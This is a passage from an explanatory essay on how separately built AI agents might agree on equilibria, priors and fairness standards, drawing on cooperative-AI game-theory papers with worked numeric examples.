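The equilibrium selection problem is that many combinations of agents can satisfy these conditions. Clifton's example is an asymmetric game of chicken that two players repeat forever. They could take turns giving way, for average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. They could choose a sequence of moves that gives them equal payoffs. Or the player who can do more damage could demand a larger share. If two teams each trained a population of agents to be fair, but by different standards from this list, the agents would clash when the populations met.

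Agents also need a prior, which is a set of initial probabilities for what they cannot observe in each other, such as a partner's payoffs or abilities. Separately built agents have no particular reason to share a prior, though the standard theory assumes they do. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem and gives the example of a Threatener that demands resources from a Target. The Target doesn't know whether the Threatener has committed to punishing a refusal.

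Suppose the Target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if punished. It should give in only if it thinks the probability that the Threatener has bound itself is above 20 per cent. The Threatener believes that the Target puts this probability at 30 per cent, so it binds itself and makes the threat. The Target actually puts it at 10 per cent and refuses. The Threatener then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. The Target would have given in if they had shared a prior of 30 per cent, and the Threatener would not have made the threat if they had shared a prior of 10 per cent.

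A shared prior prevents the disaster, but the developers could also disagree about its value, which determines whether the Target has to pay. Clifton points out that the agents could not just average the probabilities they report, because the Target would understate its own. He suggests that developers agree on a formula for how well a probability fits the evidence both agents have seen, and use the probability that fits best.

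Developers could avoid both problems by building one agent together or by agreeing on every detail of their separate agents. Clifton doubts that they will manage this, so he also proposes that they agree on a bargaining procedure and a way to set a common prior only for high-stakes encounters, such as those that might escalate into destructive conflict. The agreement would include penalties for refusing the deal that the procedure ranks as fairest.

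This should be much easier to negotiate than a universal rule, because each developer gives up its preferred outcome in only a few situations. But both agents have to recognise when they are in one, and a developer that expects to lose under the procedure has a reason to claim that the stakes are low. Clifton leaves open how agents should decide when to use the procedure.

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the post in his Alignment Newsletter, agreed that these problems are hard but preferred to say more simply that the best action depends on who the partner is, which an agent may not know. In the comments on the post, he argued that talk of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that work only for ideally rational agents. He also objected that developers who could coordinate fully would in effect deploy a single agent, so selection problems arise only between agents that don't know their partner.

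Clifton replied that developers can arrange in advance for their agents to know the relevant facts about each other. He also expected the formal approach to reveal problems and methods that would otherwise be easy to miss. The two views are compatible for a protocol, since a shared rule is one way for an agent to know what its partner will do. Shah added that outcomes should be fairly good if even one agent knows its partner. In the game above, if the first agent knows that its partner follows the Harsanyi–Selten rule, it will play B and get 3 instead of 0. However, this means that the better-informed agent gives way to its partner.

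### Disagreement about what is fair

Developers may disagree about a rule even if none of them is simply trying to win. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose developers have different but reasonable ideas of fairness. It represents each idea by a welfare function, which scores outcomes by combining the players' payoffs.

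The next table applies the four welfare functions they discuss to the game above. It assumes the agents share a public random number, so they can match on A with any agreed probability and on B otherwise.

| Welfare function | What it favours | Probability of matching on A | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Highest total | 100% | 10, 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Payoffs in proportion to each player's best possible payoff | 48% | 6.4, 2.6 |
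| Nash | Highest product | 45% | 6.2, 2.6 |
| Egalitarian | Highest payoff for the worse-off player | 10% | 3.7, 3.7 |

None of these functions has all the properties that Stastny and colleagues list as desirable. The utilitarian and egalitarian functions depend on the units of the payoffs. If the first developer uses a unit four times as large, its payoffs become 2.5 and 0.75, and B, rather than A, has the higher total. The Nash function can leave a player worse off when some payoffs in the game rise. Adding a third option can reverse the Kalai–Smorodinsky function's ranking of the first two.

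The developers may not need to agree exactly, though. Suppose each agent plays A when the public number is below the probability its own function assigns to A. A Nash agent and a Kalai–Smorodinsky agent then mismatch about 3 per cent of the time, while a utilitarian agent and an egalitarian agent mismatch 90 per cent of the time.

Welfare functions can also rule out unreasonable demands. If one equilibrium gives two developers payoffs of 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function ranks the second equilibrium higher, so a developer that insists on it can't plausibly appeal to fairness.

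Stastny and colleagues tested separately trained agents in four repeated games. Two of these, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, have a single obvious way to cooperate, and the agents typically found it. In the other two, the cooperative outcomes favour different players. There, agents did slightly worse with separately trained partners than with the partners they had trained with if both used the same welfare function, and much worse if their welfare functions differed. In a game about collecting coins, some agents also punished their partner for cheating when it was only following a different idea of fairness.

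One of their games pays 4 and 1 for matching on the first action, 2 and 2 for matching on the second, and nothing for a mismatch. The utilitarian function favours the first match and the egalitarian function the second. The Harsanyi–Selten rule selects the mixed equilibrium, which pays about 1.33 and 0.67, less for both players than either match. The two payoffs multiply to 4 in either match, and halving the first player's payoffs turns the game into battle of the sexes, in which the players have interchangeable roles. Because the rule ignores units and labels, it must treat the players alike, and only the mixed equilibrium does so.

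To reduce such failures, Stastny and colleagues gave some agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If the partner seems to be following a different function, the agent draws again from its own set, and it punishes only what it still classifies as cheating. In the repeated 4-and-1 game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

However, a partner can exploit this flexibility by insisting on the function it prefers, which an agent that accepts both will end up following. Suppose the agents play the A/B game many times, and each developer decides whether its agent accepts both equilibria or insists on its favourite. The developers then face a game of chicken. If both accept, they average about 6.5 and 2.5. If only the first insists, they get 10 and 1, and if only the second insists, they get 3 and 4. If both insist, they get nothing.

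### Why developers might refuse a coin toss

In the symmetric game of chicken from Tewolde and colleagues, each agent gets 0 if both give way and −10 if they crash. If only one gives way, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. As the traffic-light example showed, a shared coin toss beats the symmetric equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each agent gives way with the probability p that makes the average payoffs of giving way and driving ahead equal: −(1 − p) = p − 10(1 − p). This gives p = 0.9 and an average payoff of −0.1. (Tewolde and colleagues print 0.1, but their payoff table gives −0.1.) The coin toss has an average payoff of 0 and is acceptable under every impartial welfare function.

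*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains that developers may still refuse the coin toss, because each compares it with what it expects to happen otherwise. If each developer expects the other's agent to give way, each expects a payoff of 1 without the toss and only 0 with it. A developer whose agent always drives ahead expects to do better by refusing only if it is more than 10/11 (about 91 per cent) sure that the other agent will give way. Two such developers can both be that sure, although they can't both be right. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that players may claim to expect their favourite equilibrium, whatever they really believe, to get better terms.

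When the players differ in strength, a fair coin may not be the obvious choice either. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes two countries that dispute a territory and trust the same war simulator. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, war costs each 20, and the first would win with 60 per cent probability. Fighting gives them 40 and 20 on average. If they instead give the territory to the winner of one simulated war, they get 60 and 40 on average. This lottery keeps each side's chance of winning and avoids the cost of war, but both sides have to accept the 60 per cent estimate.

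### Improving every outcome instead of choosing one

Developers who can't agree on an equilibrium may still be able to agree on a change that improves every outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study such agreements, known as safe Pareto improvements. In their example, the second player in a game of chicken has a third action, Concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0 whatever the first player does. The second player would never choose it, because Swerve always gives them a higher payoff.

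Under the agreement, the players first choose Dare or Swerve in a symbolic "token game". Binding commitments then turn the result into real actions and payments.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player dares, for example, the second concedes and the first gives it 3 of the 8 points. If both dare, a lottery decides whether they actually crash or both swerve. Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, which changes no player's best response, so players should choose as they would have before. Neither does worse in any outcome, whatever they expected to happen.

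The argument depends on the assumption that players treat any two games with the same strategic structure in the same way. Agents that follow the Harsanyi–Selten rule should do this, because its comparisons do not depend on the units of the payoffs, but agents that maximise the total payoff might not, since some agreements rescale one player's payoffs more than the other's.

In the A/B game, such an agreement is possible only if the developers can pay each other. Both matches are efficient, meaning neither developer can get more without the other getting less, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no improvement is possible without payments when a game has two such outcomes. With payments, the developers could replace each of the first developer's payoffs v with 0.5v + 5. Matching on A would still pay 10 to the first developer and 1 to the second, but matching on B would pay 6.5 and 4,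 and a mismatch would pay 5 and 0. Each pair adds up to no more than 11, the most the agents can earn together, so a mixture of outcomes and payments can produce all of them.

The second developer gains nothing from this agreement and would gain nothing from any other formula of the same kind, so it has little reason to sign. Its payoff from A has to stay at 1 because the total there is already at its maximum, and any rescaling around that point would lower one of its other payoffs, 0 or 4. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider selling an outside party a contract whose value depends on the token game's result. This makes improvements possible in essentially every game where the total payoff is not fixed.

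Several improvements may be available, and developers could disagree about which to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this with programs that read each other's code and can renegotiate a bad outcome. It shows that players who choose the best program by their own beliefs are guaranteed a minimum payoff without having to coordinate on a specific improvement. Finding an improvement can also take a lot of computation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have efficient methods for several kinds of improvement, but *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) proves that, in its own setting, even deciding whether a game has an improvement is co-NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely.

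### Holding out, misreporting and early commitments

Once both agents follow the same rule, neither developer gains by departing from it in a single encounter. Under the total-payoff rule, the second developer gets 1 but would get 0 if its agent played B. The shared tie-breaking function discussed earlier is also stable, but all developers receive the same payoff under it, so they have no reason to want a different function.

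In repeated encounters, a developer might break the rule to force a change. Suppose the second agent plays B every time and the first agent gives in after k rounds. Over T rounds, the second developer gets 4(T − k) instead of T, so it gains by holding out if T is greater than 4k/3. If the first agent gives in after 30 rounds, the second developer gains if there are more than 40 rounds in total. Fixed rules have an advantage over learned conventions when interests conflict, because a developer never gains by holding out against an agent that always follows the rule.

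A developer can also follow the rule but misreport its payoffs. The Harsanyi–Selten rule selects the same equilibrium if the first developer doubles all its numbers. But if that developer claims that matching on B is worth only 2 to it, the product for B falls from 12 to 8 and the rule selects A. The second developer can respond by claiming that A is worth only 0.5 to it, which lowers the product for A to 5, so the rule selects B again. If both agents receive the same false numbers, they still match, and the lies affect only which developer gets its preferred equilibrium. If each developer lies only to its own agent, the agents apply the rule to different games and may fail to match.

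*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that users can benefit from lying to their own agents even without a selection rule. The agents learn by repeated play, while the users play a "meta-game" in which each chooses what to tell its agent. In one example, two firms with a production cost of 1/2 per unit sell the same product, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. If both report their costs truthfully, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36, or about 0.028.

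Suppose one firm tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8. Its agent produces more, the other firm's agent learns to produce less, and the lying firm's profit rises to 1/32 (about 0.031). But the other firm has the same incentive to lie. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, both firms report 2/5, overproduce, and earn only 1/50 (0.02) each. In another of the paper's examples, however, misreporting leaves both users better off than if they had told the truth.

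A developer can also change the game before the agents apply the rule. If the second developer removes action A from its agent, matching on B is the only equilibrium left, and every rule selects it. But if the first developer removes B from its agent at the same time, the agents can never match. Clifton discusses this danger as "commitment races", in which each side rushes to bind itself first, like a driver in chicken who throws the steering wheel out the window.

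Transparency can make such a race better or worse. Clifton notes that close monitoring may reveal a dangerous commitment while the other side is still preparing it. But a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it, so transparency can also encourage such commitments. A standard could require agents to choose as if a partner still had any action it removed to gain an advantage. But an agent that then plays A against a partner that can only play B gets 0 instead of 3, so its developer will be tempted to make an exception.

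### Verification and adoption

A deterministic rule makes part of compliance easy to check. If both agents log the game description they used, anyone can rerun the rule and compare its output with each agent's action. This is harder when the rule returns a mixed strategy. In chicken, where the rule requires an agent to drive ahead 10 per cent of the time, an agent that drives ahead once may be complying or cheating. After 100 encounters, a compliant agent will have driven ahead about 10 times, give or take 3, so one that has done so 25 times is almost certainly breaking the rule. If the agents instead use a public random number to choose their actions, an auditor can check each action separately.

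Logs don't show whether the reported payoffs were true. A standard could instead define payoffs by a formula based on quantities that others can measure, such as seconds of delay at a junction. This would prevent most misreporting, but a formula that ignores how urgent a journey is may lead to an outcome that one developer has good reason to reject.

Agents could also check each other before they act, as the programs in DiGiovanni and colleagues' work do by reading each other's code. An agent learns much less from reading a neural network's code, so developers would probably have to put the rule in a small separate program and prove that this program controls their agent's action. They would also need evidence that nobody replaces the program after the inspection.

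Developers are more likely to agree on a rule before they know which side their agents will be on. Tewolde and colleagues mention a long-standing link between fairness and the idea that any participant might end up in any role. If each developer's agents are in the first position half the time, each developer averages 5.5 under the total-payoff rule and 3.5 under the Harsanyi–Selten rule. Both then prefer the total-payoff rule, even though it treats one side badly in each encounter.

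The roles don't have to be evenly split. If a developer's agents are in the first position with probability s, the total-payoff rule gives the developer 1 + 9s on average and the Harsanyi–Selten rule gives it 4 − s. The developer prefers the total-payoff rule if s is above 0.3, so two developers will agree on that rule if each has the first position more than 30 per cent of the time. Car makers whose vehicles meet at thousands of junctions could easily satisfy this condition. A company whose agents always buy and one whose agents always sell could not, so they would have to offset the rule's unequal payoffs with payments or with concessions in other games.
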